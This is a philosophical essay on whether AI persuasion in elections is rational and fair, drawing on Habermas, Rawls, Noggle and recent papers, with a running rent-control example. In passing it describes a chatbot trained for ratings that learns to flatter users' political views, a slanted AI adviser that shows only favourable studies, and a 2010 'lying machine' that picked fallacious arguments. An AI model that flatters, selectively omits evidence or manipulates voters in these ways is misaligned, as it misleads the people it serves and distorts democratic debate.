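McKenna quickly dismisses the first version. Someone might become less confident that taxes on the very rich should rise after thinking over a chatbot's good arguments for lowering them. Whatever the truth about taxes, she has changed her mind in response to new reasons, and it is hard to see what is irrational about that. One could object that she has to trust the chatbot's data. He answers that people also lie, obfuscate and get things wrong, so the objection works only if AI is typically less reliable than people are.

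The second version works only if there is a better alternative to the AI. One alternative is thinking entirely for oneself, but this is rarely possible, as Hardwig argued, and McKenna suspects that it offers understanding rather than greater rationality. The other is talking to people. A well-informed and trustworthy friend is a better source than a chatbot on why the Gaddafi regime fell in Libya, but an ill-informed friend is a worse one, and few people have a friend who is well informed about everything on the ballot.

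This reply and Deller's argument are compatible up to a point. If the voter can check an argument's premises and see that the conclusion follows, she does not need to treat her feeling of conviction as evidence, so learning how often that feeling misleads people gives her little reason to doubt the conclusion. That information matters when she cannot check all the premises, as is usually the case in politics, and accepts them because the argument as a whole seems so coherent.

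Whether a voter is rational to be persuaded also depends on what she knows. Before anyone suspected moissanite, jewellers were sensible to rely on the thermal test. A voter who doesn't know that an AI can argue equally well for the opposite conclusion may be sensible too, and still end up believing something false.

### True facts that somebody else has chosen

McKenna's reply assumes that the AI offers genuine reasons, and he sets aside people who would use the AI in bad faith. But genuine reasons can mislead by omission, as the argument from San Francisco did when it left out the tenants who gained.

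Suppose ten equally good studies exist on caps like the one in the voter's city. Seven of them will have found a reduction in supply if such caps do reduce it, and three will have if they don't. The voter starts out 50% confident that such caps reduce supply, and her AI adviser tells her about three of the studies, all of which found a reduction.

If the adviser picked the three studies at random, they are very strong evidence that caps reduce supply. The chance of drawing three studies that all found a reduction is 35 in 120 if caps reduce supply and 1 in 120 if they don't, so her belief should rise from 50% to 97%. If the adviser was always going to show her three studies that found a reduction, she should stay at 50%, even though the studies are the same and everything it says about them is true. It could have found three such studies whether or not caps reduce supply.

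She usually won't know which kind of adviser she has. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it selects studies this way, her belief should rise only to 77%, and if she thinks the chance is one in two, to 56%. A small suspicion makes such a difference because a slanted adviser would always show her three favorable studies out of three, and a fair one rarely would.

So the reply does defend the voter. If she has no reason to suspect a slant, she is not irrational to move to 97%. But if caps don't reduce supply, she has reasoned well from true premises to near certainty in something false, and she would have avoided the mistake by looking at all ten studies.

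The comparison with human sources also becomes less reassuring. Human advocates are at least as selective with facts, but the voter can usually guess which side they favor. It is hard for her to estimate how likely a general chatbot is to be slanted, or in which direction. Elsewhere in the paper, McKenna worries that a few companies could decide which arguments on an issue reach the public. He treats this as a political problem, but it is also a problem for the individual voter, because what she can infer from the reasons she is given depends on how they were selected.

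Costello and colleagues provide some evidence of how much mostly accurate claims can mislead people. When they told an AI to use only accurate information in arguing for conspiracy theories, it still raised belief in them by 4.55 points. About 6% of its claims were false, so the selective use of accurate claims may not explain the whole effect. When the AI argued against the theories under the same instruction, it lowered belief by 11 points, almost as much as without the instruction.

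### Refusing to be moved

Deller considers the objection that epistemic vigilance will protect people, and answers with a dilemma. If AI arguments still persuade vigilant people, the original problem remains. If people become so vigilant that they reject good arguments along with bad ones, they lose the ability to learn from argument anyway.

Scott Alexander's blog essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* defends something close to the second option. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too, and the same happened with the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another, since Noah's Flood cannot be a memory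 both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he could not judge arguments in this field and should accept what professors of archaeology think. If someone now brings him a brilliant case about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind.

Alexander points out that this policy follows from Bayes' rule when false arguments are as convincing as true ones. He applies it only to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments, but he thinks people who are easier to out-argue should apply it more widely. He sees doctors as a good example of this policy. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest studies and then, almost immediately, that between 50% and 90% of medical studies are wrong.

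How much a voter loses by following the policy depends on the figures in the table and on how confident she was to begin with. A voter who stays at 50% loses almost nothing if being convinced would only have taken her to 51%, but a lot if it would have taken her to 75%. If someone is 90% confident in a well-founded expert consensus, a convincing argument against it from the more persuasive AI should lower that confidence only to about 89%, so ignoring the argument leaves them close to the right figure. But someone who is 90% confident in a conspiracy theory can make the same calculation, and ignoring the argument will keep him mistaken.

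Alexander admits that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. He is glad that some people never learn to ignore arguments, because although they are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

The policy is harder to follow in politics than in ancient history. Our voter may find no consensus about the cap to rely on, and she still has to vote or abstain. She also can't solve the problem by ignoring only what AI tells her, because candidates, journalists and friends will repeat arguments that came from a chatbot. The contamination Deller describes affects all persuasive arguments in circulation.

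### Mistaken moral views from a well-meaning AI

None of this requires bad intentions. Suppose a company sincerely wants its AI to reason well about ethics, and has professional philosophers grade its arguments. The AI will learn to produce arguments that philosophers find persuasive. If their judgement has blind spots, training will tend to reward flawed arguments that they miss, and the AI may become extremely good at defending a mistaken view while still being honest and helpful.

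Moral claims are harder to check than claims about rents. A formal proof can show that a moral conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are right. The company could penalise the AI whenever graders approve of an argument known to be wrong, but only on questions where somebody already knows the answer, and people rarely need help with those.

Suppose a widely used AI persuades millions of people that a city owes its existing tenants no more than it owes future ones. If they are wrong, measuring rents later would not show them that. Many would also be unable to defend their new view. McKenna quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that someone who knows only his own side of a case knows little of that side, and worries about a society in which nobody could answer the other side.

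Refusing to be persuaded has a serious drawback in ethics too. Most people once accepted slavery, and the arguments against it must have struck many of them as clever and strange. If no moral argument could change the public's mind, a misguided AI couldn't mislead people about ethics, but they would also keep whatever moral errors they have now.

### What the dispute turns on

The answer depends most on how often AI makes a convincing case for false claims compared with true ones. Developers have some control over this. GPT-5.2, one of the models that Costello and colleagues tested, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, which suggests that AI need not argue for false claims as readily as for true ones. But developers can more easily train a model to refuse to argue that chemtrails are real than to recognise the wrong side of an argument about rent control.

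Deller and McKenna also make different assumptions about how voters respond to an argument. McKenna's reply to the charge of irrationality holds up well, however persuasive AI becomes, if voters mostly take in reasons they can assess. But if they mostly go by an argument's overall impression on them, Deller is right to expect that impression to become nearly worthless as evidence.

The last question is what she would rely on otherwise. If her alternative is campaign leaflets that make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, a convincing leaflet should raise her confidence in a claim from 50% to 53%. She then loses very little by switching to an AI that should raise it to 51%. She loses much more if the AI replaces a friend who knows about housing and would admit when the facts are against him.

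## What makes political persuasion fair?

Whether persuasion is fair depends on how the persuader treats the person he is persuading, not on whether his conclusion is true. A liar can talk a voter out of a mistake and still have persuaded her unfairly. Philosophers developed their accounts of fair persuasion by thinking about people, such as candidates, canvassers, neighbours, and citizens at public meetings. Many of these accounts belong to the theory of deliberative democracy, which holds that citizens should justify laws to one another before imposing them.

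### Seeking agreement or seeking a result

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished two ways of dealing with other people. In *strategic action*, a speaker uses the listener to get a result he has already chosen. An introduction to Habermas from Tufts University gives threats, payment and selective evidence as examples. In *communicative action*, the speaker wants the listener to agree freely, on the merits of what he says, and both are asking what they should do.

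A speaker who wants the listener's agreement and one who is acting strategically to get her vote can sound the same, but they can respond differently when she raises a good objection. The first has to answer it or think again, while the second can look for another way to get her vote.

Habermas also thought that a person who says something in earnest makes three claims at once: that it is true, that it is right by norms the listener could accept, and that he means it. Usually only one of these is in question, such as truth in a report or sincerity in a confession. But the listener may challenge any of them, and the speaker must be ready to defend whichever one is challenged.

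Suppose a canvasser comes to our voter's door with the same argument against rent control that she heard earlier from a chatbot. If she questions his claim that San Francisco's landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15%, he can point to the study. If she asks why a city should protect future renters as well as present ones, he can give a moral argument. But if she doubts that he believes what he is saying, another argument won't help him. Habermas thought a speaker could show sincerity only by acting consistently with what he says, and she can't observe that in a five-minute visit.

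Habermas's "ideal speech situation" is a discussion among free and equal participants in which the strongest argument wins without coercion (summarized in EBSCO's *Habermas and Communicative Actions*). No election campaign is much like this. Canvassers try to win votes, and few expect to change their own minds. If fairness required this kind of discussion, almost all campaigning would be unfair, which seems too strict.

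The political theorist Nathaniel Klemp describes a category between deliberation and manipulation, which he calls "strategic persuasion". According to Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, Klemp considers it less desirable than deliberation but still a legitimate part of politics. A canvasser who is set on winning but tells the truth and answers questions would probably fit this description.

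### Reasons that other people could accept

Laws bind even the people who voted against them. If the rent cap passes, landlords who opposed it must still obey it. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?* (2002) that citizens therefore owe one another justifications for the laws they collectively impose. They call this obligation *reciprocity*.

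*What Deliberative Democracy Means* says that the reasons for a political decision must be public in two senses. People must give them in public, instead of thinking alone and then voting as Rousseau's ideal citizens do, and the people they address must be able to understand them. In *Why Deliberative Democracy?*, Gutmann and Thompson add that a decision binds everyone now but stays open to challenge, so someone who loses an argument this year may reopen it next year.

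People can understand a reason, such as an economist's finding, even if they cannot check it themselves. Gutmann and Thompson allow citizens to rely on experts who explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, provided that citizens also have some independent grounds for trusting them. By this standard, a canvasser who says "studies show that rent control fails" should also be able to explain in plain words what the studies compared.

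Under the *criterion of reciprocity* in John Rawls's *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), people who propose terms of cooperation must believe that others could reasonably agree to them freely and as equals, without being "dominated or manipulated". This requires more than giving reasons that others can understand. Michael Servetus, in Rawls's example, could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but he could not reasonably have accepted Calvin's reasons as a free and equal citizen. Officials and candidates fulfil what Rawls calls the *duty of civility* when they explain their positions on fundamental questions with reasons that meet this criterion.

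Appeals based only on scripture or on a secular philosophy of the good life fail this test. But Rawls lets people bring in such doctrines at any time, as long as they also give political reasons in due course. He thinks the abolitionists met this condition, however religious their speeches were, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values.

The duty applies only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and it mainly binds judges, officials, candidates and their campaign managers. Ordinary citizens fulfil it by doing what they can to hold officials to it. It does not apply to the media or to discussion in clubs and associations. Rawls insists that the duty is moral, not legal, because a legal duty would be incompatible with freedom of speech.

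He says that referendums rarely concern fundamental questions, so a canvasser arguing about a rent cap probably falls outside the duty. We can still use the criterion to tell better arguments from worse ones. A tenant could reasonably accept that future renters matter, even if she decides that present tenants matter more, but she has no reason to vote against the cap to save the canvasser's brother money.

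Rawls calls arguing from someone else's doctrine "conjecture", and he wants the speaker to explain what he is doing and admit that he does not hold the premise himself. Suppose the canvasser is an atheist and tells a Christian voter that the Bible commands hospitality to newcomers. If he admits that he does not share her faith, she can judge whether he has understood it, instead of giving him unearned trust as a fellow believer.

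### Why fair persuasion can be emotional

Several political theorists think fair persuasion doesn't have to exclude emotion. In *Saving Persuasion* (2006), Bryan Garsten argues that people judge political questions with the opinions and emotions they already have, so a speaker who wants to engage their judgement has to start from those. Tailoring an argument to an audience can therefore be a way of taking them seriously, though Garsten accepts that it can also turn into pandering or manipulation.

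In a 2009 article, Simone Chambers distinguishes "deliberative" rhetoric, which makes people think about a question, from "plebiscitary" rhetoric, which is meant only to win their support. John Dryzek, writing in 2010, considers how a speech affects public debate as a whole. He generally favours "bridging" rhetoric, which reaches people with a different outlook, over "bonding" rhetoric, which strengthens ties within a group.

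A ban on emotional speech would also keep many people out of politics. A tenant at a public meeting might describe the week her family received an eviction notice. She is frightened and angry, and she has no statistics. A rule that allowed only dispassionate argument would silence her and leave the floor to the landlords' association, which can afford an economist. Others at the meeting would also lose information, because her fear helps them understand what losing a home is like. They need to know that to decide how much weight to give current tenants' interests.

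Some emotional appeals are still unfair. Noggle sets out the political theorist Keith Dowding's proposed conditions for persuasion that is neither coercive nor manipulative. The speaker must offer the reasons that convinced him, and he must want to find the truth or reach an agreement. If he appeals to emotion, he must really feel it, and for the same reason that he wants his listeners to feel it. The tenant at the meeting satisfies this last condition. A politician breaks it if he fears immigration because immigrants may become citizens and vote for the other party, but gets voters to fear it because they think immigrants are criminals.

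Noggle describes these conditions as sufficient for avoiding manipulation, so a speaker who fails one has not necessarily manipulated anyone. A canvasser who mainly wants to win fails the condition about truth and agreement, but may still treat the voter decently.

It is also unclear whose feelings matter when a message has many authors. Noggle raises this problem for all accounts based on what the manipulator believes. A consultant may write the canvasser's script, an agency may test it, and a volunteer may read it out. The volunteer could be sincerely frightened by a story that the consultant thought was absurd.

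### Is manipulation hidden, or does it lead people astray?

Almost everyone agrees that fair persuasion excludes manipulation, but there is no agreed definition of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), define it as "hidden influence". On their view, a manipulator affects people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily notice. This matters because people who notice an influence can take it into account and resist it if they want to. If they don't notice it, someone else has had a part in their decision without their knowledge.

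The philosopher Robert Noggle defended a different account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. On his account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to make another person fall short of these standards.

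Noggle measures this by what the manipulator considers true, relevant or appropriate, just as lying depends on what the liar believes. A canvasser who thinks the 15% fall applied to the whole of San Francisco is mistaken, but he is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone either, though he adds that stirring up such fear may be worse than manipulation. Other philosophers avoid this result by using objective standards, such as whether the fear really is inappropriate.

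The two accounts disagree about the Daisy advertisement, which Lyndon Johnson's campaign used against Barry Goldwater in the 1964 US presidential election. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice insinuated that Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a classic case of political manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Viewers could also easily tell that it was meant to turn them against Goldwater.

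If manipulation has to be hidden, the advertisement was probably not manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reason this way about open temptation and open guilt trips. They think a person who knows what is happening and gives in has either been coerced by an influence she could not resist or acted on a bad reason. On Noggle's 1996 account, whether the advertisement was manipulative depends on what its makers believed. They manipulated viewers if they thought the fear was exaggerated, even though the advertisement aired on national television, but not if they thought Goldwater was dangerous enough to justify that much fear. Someone could reply that makers who thought the fear was exaggerated hid their doubts, but a viewer who assumed that campaigns exaggerate could still have been frightened.

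Influence can also be hidden without being manipulative on Noggle's account. Suppose a tenants' group asks our voter's neighbour to mention, over coffee, that his rent has doubled. The story is true, he thinks it is relevant to her vote, and she never learns that the group arranged the conversation. On Noggle's account, the neighbour is not manipulating her, because he is trying to draw her attention to something true and relevant.

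I think both accounts identify something that can be unfair. The voter heard nothing false, but she could reasonably feel used if she found out about the coffee. A viewer could reasonably resent having his fear inflated even though he knew who was doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill has argued that for many practical purposes a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. If she is right, it is best to treat openness about purpose and respect for a listener's judgement as separate standards.

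On Noggle's account, leaving out information can be manipulative. One of Noggle's examples is a charity that doesn't mention how much of its donations goes on overheads, including large salaries. By the same reasoning, our canvasser manipulates the voter if he knows that San Francisco's law helped tenants stay in their homes, thinks this is relevant to her decision, and keeps quiet about it for that reason. He can also manipulate her by giving her so many irrelevant facts that she cannot concentrate on the relevant ones, if that is his aim.

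Much ordinary campaigning would count as manipulation by this standard. A canvasser could answer that everybody knows he speaks for one side, and that the other side can supply what he omits. This is a fair answer if the voter will actually hear from the other side.

### Who gets a hearing?

Suppose both campaigns are honest and have equally good arguments. The opponents of the cap can pay for 20,000 doorstep conversations, and its supporters can pay for 2,000. If each side wins over 2% of the people it talks to, the opponents gain 400 votes and the supporters gain 40, so the opponents' extra money has given them a lead of 360 votes. If this difference in money is unfair, it makes the contest as a whole unfair, not any of the individual conversations.

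The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that democracy treats people as equals by giving each an equal say in collective decisions. He thinks this requires both an equal vote and a fair chance to influence the discussion that comes before it. Rawls similarly wants public financing of elections and public occasions for serious discussion, to free deliberation from "the curse of money". Otherwise, he thinks, corporations and other organised interests will distort public debate through large campaign contributions.

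Persuasion can also be unfair because of the persuader's position. The voter's landlord may argue against the cap in the same words as the canvasser, but the voter may wonder whether her answer will affect her lease. Rawls's criterion rules out agreement given under the pressure of an inferior social position.

It is less clear what should be equal. If 90% of a city supports the cap and every citizen has an equal say, supporters will do most of the talking. A voter who wants to compare the arguments would be better off if each side had equal time. A large budget may also come from thousands of small donations and so partly reflect how many people hold the view. And some people are better speakers than others, which no reasonable rule would try to prevent. The most defensible version of the standard is probably that wealth and office should not decide which arguments voters hear. Public financing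 serves this aim without silencing anyone, whereas spending limits restrict how people can spread their views.

### What can a voter see from her doorstep?

A voter can seldom be sure that a stranger is treating her fairly. Noggle gives the example of Smith, who makes Jones very angry. To know whether Smith manipulated Jones, we would have to know how much anger Smith thinks is appropriate, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle concludes that society would do better to teach people to feel guilty about their own manipulation than to punish it in others.

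Our voter can't see into the canvasser's mind either, but she can ask him questions, and whether he answers is what she can observe most directly. The table shows how six standards of fair persuasion apply to his visit. He can meet the first five largely through his own conduct, but the last depends mostly on how the city runs its elections.

| Standard | What it requires | What she can observe | What she must take on trust |
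|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | He does not suggest that the 15% fall covered all of San Francisco's rental housing | Whether his figure matches the published study | That the economists measured it properly |
| Sincerity | He gives reasons that he finds convincing himself | Whether he contradicts himself or tells her neighbour something different | What he and his scriptwriter believe |
| Openness about purpose | He says which campaign sent him and that he wants her vote | His badge, his leaflet and the campaign's published donors | That nobody else is behind the campaign |
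| Answerability to challenge | He responds to her objections and admits what he doesn't know | Whether he responds | Whether his answers are correct |
| Respect for judgement | He mentions the tenants who gained and does not inflate her fears | Whether he rushes her or tries to make her feel guilty | What he has left out, and why |
| Equal opportunity to influence | Money and position do not decide which side reaches her | How often each side has contacted her and what it reports spending | Whether other voters have heard both sides |

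## Do standards of fair persuasion apply to machines?

Suppose the campaign against the rent cap replaces its canvasser with a chatbot, which gives our voter the same argument about San Francisco and answers her questions. If she complains that she was treated unfairly, the campaign might reply that it never spoke to her and that the chatbot is only software. Most of the six standards of fair persuasion assume a persuader who has beliefs and aims, and who would be embarrassed to be caught breaking them.

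### Can something without intentions persuade?

McKenna raises an objection to the phrase "AI persuasion" itself. Persuasion is intentional by definition, and many people think AI systems have no intentions because they have no mental states. If so, a chatbot cannot persuade anyone, and it makes no sense to ask whether it persuaded them fairly. McKenna considers three answers to this objection.

One option is to drop the requirement that persuasion be intentional. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that AI systems may persuade people even if nobody designed them to. For example, a chatbot that a company trained to get high ratings might learn to flatter its users' political views. But then a commentator would count as persuading a follower who adopts all his opinions, even if the commentator has never heard of that follower. Noggle's account of manipulation would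 also stop working, since it depends on what the manipulator thinks is true and relevant.

Another answer is that AI systems have intentions. Williams and Bayne (2024) say in *Chatting with Bots* that we shouldn't dismiss this idea. They cite research on "function vectors", states inside a language model that stand for a task such as translating a text into Spanish. Researchers could start or stop the task across many texts by altering these states, so the states may play part of the role that intentions play in people. Still, a state that triggers translation is very different from a plan to change a voter's mind by getting her to recognise reasons.

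McKenna prefers an answer he takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which treats AI as a persuasive technology, like radio. The persuader is then the person or company using the technology, who does have intentions. But a campaign may not know which reasons its chatbot gave to whom. McKenna suggests it may be enough if the campaign intends people to change their attitude on the basis of some reasons the chatbot provides.

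This works well for the rent campaign, which chose the conclusion and left the wording to a machine, but badly for Adam Johnson, who went through his ballot with ChatGPT. OpenAI presumably did not want him to adopt any particular view of his senator, so on McKenna's account nobody persuaded him, no matter how much the answers affected his vote. Standards for general chatbots therefore need to apply to their answers whether or not anyone intended the effect.

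### Does a chatbot assert anything?

Truthfulness and sincerity seem to be standards for assertions. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has not asserted it, and would not be lying even if it were false. Williams and Bayne give three reasons for thinking that chatbots do more than the person testing the microphone. First, their output has the function of informing people. Second, people worry about a falsehood in a chatbot's answer but not about the same falsehood in a story they asked it to write, which suggests that they take only the answer as a claim. Third, chatbots usually defend and explain their claims, and retract them when someone shows that the claims are unsupported, as people who assert things should.

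Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that chatbots cannot assert anything because nobody can sanction them. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a sanction works only if losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism without being harmed by it, and nobody would say that it makes assertions. A canvasser caught lying may lose his job and his neighbours' respect, whereas a chatbot itself has nothing to lose, although its owner does.

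Some positions fall in between. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, from which they can still learn about the world. Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots on a par with calculators. They instead compare a chatbot to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only partly, so they call what she does "proto-assertion" and think chatbots do something similar.

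The standard of truthfulness applies to a chatbot's sentences whether or not the chatbot is asserting them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that these sentences can be true or false, without assuming that the chatbot performs any speech act. If a campaign's chatbot writes that San Francisco's landlords cut the city's whole rental supply by 15%, the sentence is false even if nobody asserted it, and a voter can check it as she would check a human canvasser's claim.

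Truthful speakers also avoid implying they have evidence when they have none. In an example from *The Polite Liar* (2025), a chatbot with no access to a calendar states that a meeting is at 3 PM. The time may be right, but the user will assume the chatbot had a source for it. A chatbot that writes "studies show" without having looked up any studies misleads the user in the same way.

The standard of sincerity is harder to apply to machines. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, tests chatbots against the three claims that Habermas thought every earnest speaker makes, and concludes that chatbots have no inner states to be sincere about. Williams and Bayne are less certain. They describe a study that found patterns of internal activity in two of Meta's Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted activity along these patterns,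 the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. If such methods became reliable, researchers could compare a chatbot's argument with what the model represents as true, which nobody can do with a human canvasser. But Williams and Bayne claim only that these internal states are somewhat like beliefs.

A campaign chooses the conclusion its chatbot argues for, so the campaign's sincerity matters more to voters than the chatbot's. Even a perfect test of this kind wouldn't measure that. The campaign can't believe every argument in 20,000 conversations it has never read, but it can check a sample and stop the chatbot from using arguments that the campaign would be ashamed to make itself.

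### Who answers when the voter objects?

A canvasser responds to objections and takes responsibility if his response turns out to be wrong. A chatbot can respond to objections indefinitely and may persuade someone, but Monti thinks the voter can't convince it in the way she could convince another person. It also can't question the rules its developers gave it. If they ban a word, it can neither use the word nor argue for lifting the ban. A canvasser with a script has little more freedom while talking to a voter, but he can tell the campaign afterwards that the voter found a flaw in it. Monti thinks chatbots could come closer to real dialogue by showing which sources influenced an answer.

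Taking responsibility is a bigger problem. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that even a chatbot capable of assertion might lack the agency and social standing to apologise. If the voter points out the error about San Francisco and the chatbot writes "I apologise", she has probably not received an apology from anyone.

One solution is to hold the owner responsible for what a machine says. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old sent to buy flour by her father, who is responsible for her request. Williams and Bayne reply that this suits an organisation that has endorsed its system's output in advance, such as a police department that lets a machine issue traffic fines, but that a general chatbot has nobody who is obviously responsible in this way. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), no single person fully controls what such a system produces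 in a given conversation.

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that people who state something are responsible to the listener in particular for its truth. If a neighbour wrongly tells our voter that the bank opens on Sundays, she in particular is entitled to complain. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that goes on learning in its owner's home and one day wrongly reports that the sun is shining. Amazon would have to answer for a defective product, but Löhr thinks neither Amazon nor anyone else would be responsible to the user for this one statement. His preferred solution is to widen the idea of responsibility to cover the chatbot itself.

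Being unable to predict what a chatbot will say is a weak excuse for the company that makes it. An employer often has to answer for an employee's mistake without having predicted it, and a company could do the same for its chatbot. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which OpenAI argued that it was not responsible for ChatGPT's statements, and another in which Character.AI implied that the user was responsible for what a chatbot had written. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, however, argues that a chatbot's output can support a defamation claim even though no human spoke. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports his reasoning that people have long brought such claims over human errors in designing or operating machines. The same article mentions a complaint that Meta's Llama falsely described a man called Starbuck as a participant in the January 6 Capitol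 riot.

Defamation law could help a candidate in Starbuck's position but not our voter, because a false claim about housing supply defames nobody. A standard in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) might help her more. It entitles a machine to state something in public only if the grounds are recorded and people can see where they came from, whether they apply to the case and how to contest them. For the 15% figure, the chatbot would have to link to the study, state which buildings it covered, and give the address of someone at the campaign who corrects mistakes.

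### Sophists, barristers and canvassers

McKenna's Sophistry Argument starts with the idea that human persuaders have "skin in the game". Someone who argues against rent control either believes what they say or has to look as if they do. A chatbot has no such commitment, and will explain to anyone who asks why eating meat is wrong, and then why it isn't. McKenna compares it to the sophists of ancient Greece, who were paid to help customers defend either side of a question. If people are right to distrust sophists, they should distrust persuasive AI too.

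*Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) defines a sophist more narrowly, as someone who offers a persuasive argument that he knows is, or may well be, invalid or based on a false premise. It describes the "lying machine", a 2010 program that kept its own conclusions separate from its predictions of how its audience would reason badly, and used those predictions to choose arguments. Choosing arguments this way is unfair by almost any standard. But McKenna's sophist may use only good arguments, so it is less obvious what he does wrong. McKenna himself notes that when people lie, it is often because they have a stake.

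Barristers also argue on instruction. In England they generally have to take a case in their field whatever they think of the client. Every day they do something close to openly arguing for what they do not believe, although McKenna suggests that this is unlikely to work. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to an AI, and they can hardly have mistaken it for a sincere supporter of the candidate.

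People accept this from barristers partly because a court limits the harm. Everyone knows who is paying, the other side has a barrister too, and a barrister who knowingly misleads the court can lose the right to practise. When our voter is alone with a campaign's chatbot, she may know who is paying, but she has neither of the other two protections.

A paid canvasser is a closer comparison. Only the voter can argue back on the doorstep, and no judge is listening. The professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments argued for positions the researchers assigned them. That seems a decent way to earn a living, so arguing for whichever side pays is not unfair in itself.

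A canvasser who is told to frighten pensioners with a story he knows is false can leave it out, resign or call a newspaper. A campaign that needs 200 canvassers has to find 200 people willing to use the script, whereas a campaign with a chatbot needs only the few people who write its instructions. The nearest substitute for a canvasser's refusal is a model that refuses some requests, as GPT-5.2 did when researchers asked it to promote conspiracy theories, but the developer decides how much the model refuses.

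### A few owners and the supply of arguments

McKenna worries mainly about who supplies the arguments. No one person can think of every good argument on an issue, so people rely on a "marketplace of arguments" to which friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks contribute. Ideally, it offers a representative sample, with the main arguments on every side and a fair share of the minor ones. AI can produce arguments far faster than people, and only a handful of companies have the money and skill to build the leading models. McKenna concludes that these companies could determine which arguments the public hears, even if they mean well.

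Suppose 100,000 people vote on the rent cap, 20% of them ask a chatbot about it, and 70% of those use the same one. One company then selects the arguments that reach 14,000 voters, seven times as many as the cap's supporters could visit. Suppose also that it usually selects four arguments against the cap and two for it, that all six are sound, and that the company sincerely considers this a fair balance. None of these voters has heard a lie or been manipulated. Yet the company, which has not won an election or an argument, has had more influence over the city's debate than any citizen.

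Checking the chatbot's facts would not reveal this problem, because it is a failure of equality rather than honesty. It differs from a campaign's financial advantage because the company didn't need to pay for any of these conversations or want a particular result. Newspaper owners have had similar power, but their rivals could at least read what they printed.

McKenna probably overstates one of the barriers to competing with these companies. In the *Science* study, researchers made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a tenants' group may not need billions of dollars to have a persuasive chatbot. But the group can't easily get an audience, because people already take their questions to a few general chatbots. That habit would give those chatbots' owners an advantage even if anyone could build an equally good model.

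### Public debate and formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions. They reviewed projects that used the models to summarise what citizens say, combine their opinions into one statement, predict how they would vote, or run their discussions. One project used GPT-4 to write statements representing people's views on abortion, and 84% of participants thought their statement did this very well.

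Lazar and Manuali object that a decision procedure also has to satisfy the people who lose. The losers of a majority vote can see how the result came about, but if a language model produces the result, they can't inspect how it got there, repeat the process or rule out tampering. When models summarize public consultations, they tend to keep common points and miss rare ones, such as a warning from the few people whom a policy would seriously harm. And a citizen who lets an AI vote for her no longer takes part in politics or changes her mind by meeting people who disagree.

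Lazar and Manuali were more hopeful about the informal public sphere, where people look for information and argue with each other. Language models could moderate discussions there, reorder social media feeds, translate official information for people who struggle with the national language, and answer conspiracy theories with tailored counterarguments. They did not think the models they were writing about could be trusted with these jobs yet, but thought developers could train and test models to do them.

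Their distinction keeps AI out of the vote count on the rent cap, but not out of the weeks before the vote, when our voter is making up her mind. The few companies McKenna discusses would also have the most influence in those weeks. Keeping AI out of formal decisions therefore makes it more important to have fair standards for its part in public debate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

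Developers have already written such standards for their own chatbots. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Taken literally, this would stop a chatbot from talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. Under a later version, introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should instead avoid "steering users with an agenda" and be objective by default, while remaining willing to explore any topic from any perspective. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post about that version, also lists rules against lying and against helping with the "targeted manipulation of political views".

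According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, businesses that build on OpenAI's models may give a chatbot a specialised role, but they may not present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. OpenAI can cut off access for anyone who breaks its policies, but it has no such control over people who run another company's model on their own computers.

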